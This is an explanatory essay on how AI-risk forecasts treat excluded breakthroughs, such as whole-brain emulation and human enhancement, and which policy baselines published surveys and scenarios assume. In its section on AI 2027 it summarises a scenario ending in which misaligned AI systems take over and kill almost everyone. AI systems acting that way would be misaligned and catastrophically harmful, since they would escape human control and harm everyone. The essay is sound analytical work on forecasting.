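A separate argument in the AI Futures Project's comment thread was about technologies that make people more intelligent. One commenter asked why *AI 2040* ignored likely progress in other fields. The commenter said that brain-computer interfaces might raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, or 45 to 60 IQ points, and that gene editing or brain emulation might succeed too. The commenter saw a good chance that some of these technologies would work before AI took off, given ten extra years and powerful AI to help with the research.

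The problem of many small exclusions applies here too, and there is a reason to raise the probability of each excluded breakthrough. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research should normally expect it to speed up biology too. She should allow for some acceleration even if biology moves more slowly, as it may, because experiments on living things take time and children have to grow up.

One of the scenario's authors replied that he didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to help that much, and that if he had, he would probably have written "a different scenario". He left the technology out because he thought it improbable, though he agreed it would be decisive if it worked. Another member of the team, who hadn't looked into the interfaces much, thought it plausible that they should play a bigger role.

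People who knew the biology only partly agreed with the first commenter. The commenter had cited an essay on editing the genes of adults, but one of its writers now considered it far too optimistic. He thought altering embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades and deserved a mention in any scenario that long. Another commenter thought such methods would very likely add two standard deviations and quite possibly three to six.

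These probabilities mean little without a time horizon. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. An enhanced child conceived in 2028 would be about one by then, and only about 11 in 2040. A forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2030 without a pause can leave out enhanced children, even if she is certain the technology will work, but she would need to include them in a forecast that assumes a 40-year pause.

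A related exchange in the thread shows why it helps to define the event. A commenter argued that a long pause would be much more valuable if people used it to enhance human intelligence. At first, the author who replied thought this meant a small number of exceptionally gifted children, but the commenter meant raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations. The author then said the larger change was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60.

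The commenter and the author also disagreed about whether enhancement would make the world safer. The commenter thought that most enhanced people would want to prevent a race to superintelligence and might find ways to delay it for longer. The author worried that enhanced people would race too, only faster, and noted that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent. If nobody knows whether a breakthrough would lower or raise the risk, a forecaster can't assume that leaving it out offsets leaving out others.

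The author also said he wrote little about enhancement because the subject upsets people, though he would have covered it anyway if he had thought it important enough. Someone who read only the scenario couldn't tell whether he left it out because it was unlikely or because it upsets people.

### Longer lives without AI

A medical breakthrough might hardly affect the risk from AI but still change what people should do about it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compared launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People keep dying of age and disease during a delay, so many of his models favor launching even at a high risk of catastrophe.

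If doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die while waiting for it. A commenter complained that Bostrom had paid too little attention to this possibility, and a defender pointed to the paper's section on shifting mortality rates. In that section, Bostrom finds that the best waiting times become longer if the annual risk of death falls to 1 in 1,400, about that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, a person would have about a 3.5% chance of dying during a 50-year wait.

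Bostrom also points out that the breakthrough needn't have happened yet to justify waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AI, when it would be much safer. Most people alive today could expect to live that long, and their total risk of dying during the wait would be lower than their current risk over ten years.

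The commenter replied that Bostrom had worked out what would follow from a medical breakthrough but had not estimated how likely one was. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who treats the paper's main results as advice. The commenter's claim that those results assume the probability is close to zero is less fair. They are conditional on a particular death rate, and a reader who expects better medicine can use the results for a lower rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns in its opening note that it omits other factors that matter for choosing the best timeline overall.

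If development continues at the same pace, an AI takeover is probably about as likely with good anti-ageing drugs as without them. A forecaster can therefore leave the drugs out of a no-pause risk estimate even if she thinks they are likely. Someone deciding whether to wait has to consider them, because they could turn a short wait into one of 50 years.

### A test for exclusions

Readers can judge an exclusion if the forecaster states the event, its probability, the period covered, and whether it would raise or lower the risk. "A new AI paradigm" is too vague, but "someone trains a human-level AI on one gaming chip by 2035" lets people disagree about the probability of the same event.

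The period a forecast covers matters even for events that are unlikely in any given year. A breakthrough with a steady 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance of happening within five years and an 18% chance within 20. A forecaster who extends her forecast from 2031 to 2046 should therefore check whether she can still leave out the same events.

It also helps if the forecaster says roughly how much an omitted breakthrough would change the risk. Suppose she reports a 60% risk and says she has left out an invention that has a 2% chance of arriving by 2035 and would cut the risk to 20%. A reader who thinks the invention has a 15% chance can include it and get 54%, without guessing at the rest of her reasoning.

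As a rule of thumb, a forecaster can leave out an event if including it would change her estimate by less than the precision she claims. All the events she leaves out must also pass this test together. If she reports her estimate to the nearest five points, the single 2% event in the first example passes easily, but the ten 3% events do not.

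## Why is a sudden breakthrough in whole-brain emulation left out?

Whole-brain emulation is a good test of that rule, because success could greatly change the risk from AI and researchers have published detailed estimates of what it would take. If a laboratory could copy a trusted safety researcher onto a computer, it might run many copies of her at several times human speed. They could then do years of safety work before anyone built something dangerous. Developers might also reach superintelligence by improving an emulated mind until it surpassed every human. That route is attractive because the mind would start out with human values.

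A model is an emulation only if it works for the same reasons as the brain it copies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast this with a simulation, which only has to give similar outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Max Schons, who led the report, describes emulation in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* as replicating "the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior".

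### From a brain to a program

Technicians would first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. This destroys the brain, so the person would have to be already dead or willing to die.

Researchers would then photograph every slice. Electron microscopes can show individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, but the images are grey and reveal little about the chemistry. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as 20 times its size. Ordinary light microscopes can then pick out the synapses, and researchers can stain particular proteins to learn what kind of signal each synapse carries.

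Software traces each neuron from image to image to reconstruct the wiring. It sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two into one, so people have to check its work for mistakes. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for worms and fruit flies. The largest human sample imaged at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

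A wiring diagram doesn't show how neurons respond to inputs or change over time, so researchers also have to learn the rules for both. Some rules work in milliseconds, such as those that determine when a neuron fires. Others govern how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, or form and disappear over days and weeks. An emulation without the slower rules might act normally for a few minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories, so it would make a poor researcher.

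Research on small animals shows how hard this step is. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated it. The best recordings of its neural activity cover about half its neurons, partly because the worm twists so much that software loses track of them. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the full wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and 91% of its 164 predictions matched experiments on feeding and grooming. But most of the model's neurons were inactive, and it couldn't learn or fly.

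Recordings in mammals are much further from complete. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers will have to use only shape and chemistry to predict how most neurons in a large brain behave. Schons calls this approach speculative.

### Checking the 2026 estimates

In a memo published online in 2026, one author concluded that emulation probably won't arrive early enough to matter while people are developing advanced AI. The author states at the top that the ideas and most of the main text are their own, but that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed cost and computing calculations. Those calculations are worth checking against the 2025 report, on which the memo relies heavily.

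The memo puts the work of scanning a human brain with electron microscopes at about 190,000 microscope-years. One microscope would take that many years, or 190,000 microscopes could do it in one. The author starts from 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain and multiplies by 2,400, the ratio of the two brains' volumes. The memo describes the mouse scan as if it had already happened, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in this detail. Other estimates for the mouse are higher:

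| Source of the mouse estimate | Microscope-years for a mouse | Scaled up to a human |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 memo | 80 | about 190,000 |
| Wellcome Trust report of 2023, as cited by Schons | about 100 | about 240,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 200 to 250 | 480,000 to 600,000 |

The third estimate comes from their remark that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. By that estimate, the memo's figure for humans is too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

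The memo also gives a figure of 16,000 microscope-years for an optimised form of expansion microscopy. Its inputs match the 2025 report. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A different microscope records about 56 times as many data points per second, and dividing by 56 gives 16,000. But the faster microscope's images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron, and nobody has combined its speed with the first team's detail, so the 16,000 figure is a target for engineers. If the tissue needs several rounds of staining, the time and cost rise in proportion.

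The memo estimates that the scan would cost around $100 billion with electron microscopes and $4 billion with the optimised method. Schons gets about $100 billion for a first human wiring diagram by scaling up the expected cost for a mouse. The memo also budgets $2.4 billion for a year's cloud storage of the images, assuming about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) before hundredfold compression. Zanichelli and colleagues expect 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which would raise the storage bill to between $5 billion and $7 billion.

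The memo's summary dates human emulation to the mid-2040s at the earliest. Schons, whom the memo quotes in support, wrote "late 2040s" and called that optimistic. He assumed that researchers would first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons and allowed for a further 20 to 50 years, which could push the date as far as the 2090s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports an older estimate within this range, from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of about a 50% probability by 2064.

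Schons's date is also for an easier achievement than the one forecasters usually exclude. He expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories or personality. A generic brain might be very useful for science, but a laboratory couldn't use it to copy a trusted researcher. According to the memo, Schons's endpoint also leaves out long-term learning, but this is less clear because he says any emulation must model changes in wiring.

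### How many emulations could the world run?

The author estimates that one emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, or the equivalent in newer chips. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take about 200,000 H100s. Neurons typically fire only a few times a second, so most of those updates would be wasted. The author therefore assumes software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it.

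Memory then becomes the limit. The memo estimates that storing the current state of 170 trillion synapses takes about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would require roughly 40,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that developers can also drop many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has yet tested in a detailed brain model.

Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons. The memo's neurons are more detailed, so the match is partly luck. The closest thing to a test came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. They guessed most of the wiring and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed.

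The memo projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips each, they could run:

40,000,000 / 20,000 = 2,000 emulations

If emulations got 1% of the chips, there would be 20 of them, or between 10 and 40 over the memo's full range. The author thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. At higher speeds, the chips could not finish calculating and exchanging signals before the next step was due. Twenty emulations working round the clock at five times human speed would do as much in a week as 420 people working 40 hours each.

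That would be enough for a useful research institute, but the same 1% of chips could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. Renting the chips for one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. Even at top speed, an emulation would cost $8,000 for each hour's worth of human work, compared with about $200 for a highly skilled person. A laboratory would pay that much only if it needed a human mind it could trust and couldn't hire enough living people.

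A version that needs less computation might change this. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's abilities might take about 10^15 operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the memo's figure for an emulation. To reduce the computation, developers might, for instance, train a small neural network to imitate the full emulation. The memo's author could not estimate how well this would work and doubted that such a copy would stay faithful to the person over months or years.

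### Unlikely before advanced AI

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation is unlikely to arrive first. Someone who shares those expectations can reasonably exclude it from a no-pause forecast, but this timing argument doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to mapping a mammal's brain, since preserved tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. The physical limits they describe apply to recording every neuron in a living brain.

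A sudden breakthrough is especially unlikely because so much of the work is physical. Scanning a human brain in a year with the optimised method would take 16,000 microscopes, and according to the memo, manufacturers produce only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind annually. Researchers would also want to emulate a mouse first, because they can't rescan a human brain if they discover afterwards that they missed an important protein. Outsiders would probably notice some of this work well before the first human brain was emulated.

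Superintelligent AI could speed up the work, but the memo still estimates that it would take at least about a year. Learning the rules might take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice might take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Each step mostly depends on the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The memo considers six months just about possible if nearly everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. Its summary gives a more cautious estimate of several years.

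In a forecast without a pause, AI keeps improving during that year. If the dangerous period is short, it may be over before the first emulation is ready. A forecaster who expects several years between AGI and superintelligence, or who thinks AGI is far away, has less reason to leave emulation out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that emulation has its own technical bottlenecks and may not slow down if deep learning does. If AGI takes until 2070, emulation could easily come first.

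### What a pause changes

According to the memo, whole-brain emulation would be of little use if AI development continues unchecked, and most of its possible value lies in worlds where governments have agreed to a global moratorium. A long pause would give researchers time to develop emulation, but the moratorium might not last long enough.

Suppose, as the author does, that a moratorium is equally likely to collapse in any month. If it lasts L years on average, the probability that it lasts at least T years is:

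P(lasts at least T years) = e^(−T/L)

T depends on when the pause starts. If governments stop AI development only after AI can do most of the research, emulation might take about one more year. If they had stopped it in 2026, scientists would have had to do the research without that AI, and Schons's optimistic date would have been about 22 years away.

| Average length of the pause | Chance it lasts 1 year | Chance it lasts 22 years |
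|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | under 1% |
| 10 years | 90% | 11% |
| 40 years | 98% | 58% |

These are upper limits on the chance of emulation during the pause, because the research could fail or take longer. A pause might slow emulation directly if it restricted chips or the AI tools that trace neurons. But it might also leave many AI chips idle. If governments let emulations use all 40 million H100 equivalents in the memo's example, 2,000 emulations running at top speed could do the work of 42,000 people.

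Leaving out a breakthrough can't change an estimate by more than the breakthrough's probability, so the exclusion costs little when emulation has a 1% chance of arriving in time. The researcher in the opening example put the risk of catastrophe at 40% without a pause and 10% with one. Suppose she had ignored emulation in both cases, and that it would halve the risk if it arrived. Adding a 1% chance of it to her no-pause estimate lowers that estimate from 40% to 39.8%. If her pause would last 40 years on average and emulation has the full 58% chance, her other estimate falls from 10% to 7.1%:

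0.58 × 0.05 + 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.071

She can ignore the first change, but the second removes more than a quarter of the risk she reported for a pause. Leaving out a sudden breakthrough in whole-brain emulation is therefore much safer in a no-pause forecast than in one that assumes a pause of several decades. A ten-year pause falls between these cases, and whether a forecast can leave the breakthrough out then depends mostly on whether researchers have advanced AI to help them.

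The memo's estimate of what funding would achieve looks more dismissive because it answers a different question. The author gives a 1% chance to a world in which emulations are useful and countries agree on a moratorium. In that world, having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would reduce existential risk by ten percentage points, and an extra $100 million spent before AGI would raise the chance of having them in time by 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying the three gives a reduction in risk of three in a million. The result is small mostly because the author doubts that there will be a moratorium and that early spending would speed things up much. Someone forecasting what happens during a moratorium already assumes there is one, and can think emulation quite likely even if a donation today would hardly bring it forward.

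### Reasons to include emulation anyway

More money could bring emulation forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions, perhaps ten times more, so a rich government or a few large companies could pay for it. The memo's author agrees that spending on the scale of AI would meaningfully shorten the timeline but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI.

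Europe has already tried a large project in this area. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, and the European Union later pursued related goals through its Human Brain Project, with roughly €1 billion over a decade. The State of Brain Emulation Report's website acknowledges that several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected, but adds that scientists now have reconstructions of insect brains and far more data. Even with more money for microscopes, researchers would still have to wait for neurons to mature.

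Automated reconstruction has already lowered estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the work would take up to 17 years, with human checking alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, though in the same essay he also puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. One reason for the lower estimates is PATHFINDER, a Google tool that reduces human checking by a factor of about 80. Another is a method that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart.

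A human brain would still need much better tools. Based on earlier work with human tissue, the memo estimates that checking would take 3.5 hours per neuron, or 300 billion hours for a whole brain. An 80-fold reduction would leave almost 4 billion hours, about a year's work for two million people. AI may well eliminate the remaining work, since checking is almost entirely digital. Schons doubts that the whole process would speed up as much, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling living or preserved tissue.

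Some critics of emulation research worry that it would speed up AI well before anyone emulated a person. Scientists will understand parts of the brain before they understand all of it, and a good model of how neurons learn might be enough to build a more capable AI, which would not necessarily have human values. The danger grows if researchers fill the gaps in their knowledge by training the model to perform well, because it is easier to find a learning rule that works than the one humans use. These critics may welcome a complete emulation but still oppose most of the research that leads to it.

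The memo predicts that the effect on AI would be small. It estimates that neuroscience has contributed very little to AI in the past five years, and that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The one-day figure is an average, but the critics are mainly worried about a rare discovery. Such a discovery could be the kind of brain-like algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, in which case brain research would produce a new AI paradigm long before it produced an emulated person.

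A forecaster who excludes whole-brain emulation should therefore say whether she also excludes partial models of the brain, which could arrive decades earlier and, if the critics are right, would raise the risk. She can easily defend excluding a complete emulation from a no-pause forecast to 2035, but the arguments about microscopes and chips don't justify ignoring a useful discovery about how neurons learn.

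## What baselines do published forecasts use?

Forecasters rarely list the breakthroughs they leave out. When they state a baseline at all, it is usually a sentence about policy, and readers can interpret the same forecast differently depending on how they read that sentence.

### Business as usual

In autumn 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The first, called business as usual, assumes that organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and take no further measures aimed specifically at AI risk. The second assumes that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

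The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion would qualify, though it would be far less severe than extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

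| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate from the experts who rated each risk was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, although none fell below 5%. The percentages can't be added to get an overall risk because one disaster could fall under several headings, and the experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

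The highest risk ratings tended to fall the most, but the study's data don't show which of several possible reasons explains this. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or high ratings may have had more room to fall. Some experts may also have believed that mitigation was already under way, which would make the scenarios less distinct. For example, one expert could count a rule that a government had announced but not yet enforced as existing practice, while another could count it as a new measure.

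The business-as-usual scenario excludes new AI-specific mitigations, including a government pause, licensing laws and testing rules. Its risk ratings should therefore normally be higher than estimates that assume only that there is no pause. But existing practice in autumn 2025 still included Anthropic's old pledge to pause under certain conditions, which the company could have honoured within the scenario.

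The second scenario is vaguer because Saeri and colleagues kept its description short. They worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on numbers with no clear meaning. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies as a result. Most people would probably not call a global halt pragmatic, but someone might if they agreed with Colbourn that only a halt can prevent a takeover.

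The ratings may also be too high in both scenarios. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do.

### A question with no policy condition

The most widely quoted survey of AI researchers has no stated baseline for its main risk question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the first three rounds used almost identical questions.

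The general question about extinction is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It doesn't mention policy or set an end date. A researcher who takes the question literally should give an all-things-considered forecast, but she could also imagine development continuing much as it does now and give the risk for that. The results don't show which kind of answer each researcher gave.

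The AI Impacts question has no end date, so a pause would affect the answer less than it would affect a forecast to 2030. A ten-year global halt starting in 2027 would remove most of the risk of an AI takeover by 2030, even if it did nothing to make the technology safer. If the AI Impacts question is taken literally, the same halt would lower the answer only if it made the catastrophe less likely to ever happen.

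In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for that round. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 people remained.

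The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Researchers could also have changed their answers because they expected governments to act differently, even if nobody changed their mind about how dangerous AI would be without a response.

The 2023 survey's forecasts of when AI would outperform people assume that science continues "undisrupted" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A ban on training advanced systems would presumably count as a disruption, while a law requiring safety tests probably would not. The dates are therefore close to a no-pause forecast, but the extinction figures are not. Combining them, for instance to work out the extinction risk by 2047, mixes two baselines.

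Small changes in wording can shift this survey's forecasts by decades. In 2023 the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047. The median date for the automation of all human occupations was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years, between 2042 and 2098. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large.

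The extinction question also came in several versions. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors reported in the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 round that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. None of this shows how much adding a policy condition would change the answers, but it would be surprising if it made no difference.

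Language models give answers close to the researchers' median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023.

The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Surveys, forecasters or experts came up in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably repeat what people have written. If so, a user who asks a model for the risk "by default" may get a mix of numbers that rest on different baselines.

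### One added sentence

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the AI Impacts question to people attending a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 and added a policy condition: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Soares, who is president of MIRI, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him on stage.

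The condition rules out a government pause and most regulation strict enough to hinder a company. It allows a company to stop voluntarily, so the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year would have been compatible with it. This makes it narrower in one respect than a baseline that excludes only pauses, but wider than a baseline that counts voluntary halts as pauses.

The 89 people who answered both before and after the talk chose from seven ranges. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Their mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers.

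A simple calculation shows how much of this gap the added sentence could explain. The overall probability of catastrophe can't be lower than the part of it that comes from futures in which companies proceed unimpeded:

P(C) ≥ P(unimpeded) × P(C | unimpeded)

Suppose that the researchers and the Harvard audience held the same beliefs and gave different estimates only because they were asked different questions. If we treat each group's mean as one person's estimate, P(C) is 0.162 and P(C | unimpeded) is 0.505, so P(unimpeded) can be at most 0.162 / 0.505, or about 32%. The researchers would then have to believe there was at least a 68% chance that outsiders would get in the companies' way. That minimum assumes such interference would remove the risk entirely, and if some risk remained, the chance of interference would have to be higher.

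It is much more likely that the two groups disagreed about the danger. People who attend an evening talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a typical audience, and AI advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares mention both problems and the added sentence.

After the talk, the median answer to the same question rose to the 60–80% range and the mean rose to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, the mean rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. An hour of discussion can evidently move some people's estimates a good deal even when the baseline stays the same. To isolate the effect of the condition, a survey would have to give the extra sentence to only a random half of its respondents.

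### Forecasting what the panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of specialists, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to a comment under its forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported a 23% probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, then corrected this after criticism. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

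Two experts could both answer 23% while holding different forecasts. One might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and expect nobody to call it rapid otherwise.

The corrected wording does not specify which policies to assume, so a panelist who expects governments to pause AI should expect fewer colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. A low number could therefore mean that the panel expects technical obstacles or regulation. The wording also concerns the pace of progress, not a catastrophe.

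Forecasters in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to Saeri and colleagues, who also cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The 2030 forecasts are far below the ratings in their own study, but the tournament definition they cite required about 800 million deaths, while their study's required only one million deaths or a large enough financial loss.

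### Scenarios that branch

The AI Futures Project has used two baselines. In its 2026 timeline updates, the team estimates when AI will reach certain capabilities if progress is as fast as technically feasible, with neither rules nor companies' own caution slowing development. These dates are therefore too early for a no-pause forecast that assumes some restraint short of a pause. If such restraint cut the pace of research by 20%, a milestone four years away at full speed would be five years away.

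The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, follows a single story until late 2027 and then splits into two endings. Researchers at the leading American company find evidence that their best system is misaligned, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, the race with China continues, and AI systems eventually take over and kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the system and brings in outside researchers, who help build more transparent successors that people can control.

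If a pause means that governments stop every leading developer for at least six months, both endings belong in the no-pause baseline. Even in the slowdown ending, the company builds superintelligence in 2028, only months after the two endings split. A longer delay appears only in the later *AI 2040: Plan A*. The two endings show how much outcomes could vary within the baseline, but readers can't turn them into a risk estimate because neither ending is given a probability.

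MIRI's Technical Governance Team describes four paths in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team considers "the default trajectory" unacceptably likely to end in human extinction, but the summary of its argument gives no probability. The four paths are:

- Light-Touch, in which private companies continue to develop AI with little government intervention
- a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control it alone
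- Threat of Sabotage, in which countries hold back AI by threatening to disrupt one another's projects
- Off Switch and Halt, in which countries first build the means to stop dangerous development and then, at some point, stop it.

The team treats Light-Touch as the default because it is the easiest to put in place. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under Light-Touch and the US National Project, medium under Threat of Sabotage, and low under a halt, which might have to last for decades.

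Yet the team doesn't expect Light-Touch to last. It has seen no credible account of how the arrangement could remain stable, and it expects governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. "Default" here means the path that requires no new decision, which may not be the most likely one. A no-pause baseline would also have to include the US National Project, and probably Threat of Sabotage, unless the forecaster counts deliberate interference with a rival as a pause. She would then weight each path by her estimate of its likelihood.

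The team rates the risk of losing control as high under both Light-Touch and the US National Project, so this choice makes little difference to that risk if most of the weight is on those two scenarios. It matters more for other dangers, because the team expects a greater risk of war from a national project and a greater risk of misuse from Light-Touch, where companies are likely to release powerful models openly.

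### Five scenarios and no default

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose no baseline. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another is whether a method exists for aligning systems that people can no longer supervise.

A third question is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have made a binding agreement restricting AI development above some threshold. The agreement could ban such development altogether or allow it only at designated international companies. A ban would be a pause, but the designated companies might keep advancing the frontier, so a "yes" doesn't settle whether AI development has paused.

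Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After consulting outside experts, it settled on five scenarios, each with more than one possible ending. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes each scenario year by year.

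Each scenario has its own "baseline assumptions". In The Plateau, companies run short of good training data, AI agents remain unreliable, and investors lose interest. In Big AI, a few American companies build highly capable agents that still need human oversight. The other three scenarios are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows the growth of computing power used for training, and one of the endings is called Unstable Pause. The pause happens during the scenario and is not assumed at the start.

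The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each possibility. Readers can't infer the likelihoods by counting scenarios either. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted these futures because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because it thought them unlikely.

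This approach suits a government that wants a policy to work in several futures. It is less useful for estimating risk, because a reader who wants a no-pause forecast has to decide which endings to exclude and assign probabilities to the rest.

### Estimates that include a response

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.

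Ord said his estimates allowed for people taking the risks seriously and working to reduce them. His numbers would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources staying where they were, but he thought that would have been misleading because he expected a response. His one in ten is therefore an all-things-considered forecast, and quoting it as the risk "if nothing changes" understates the risk he saw in that scenario.

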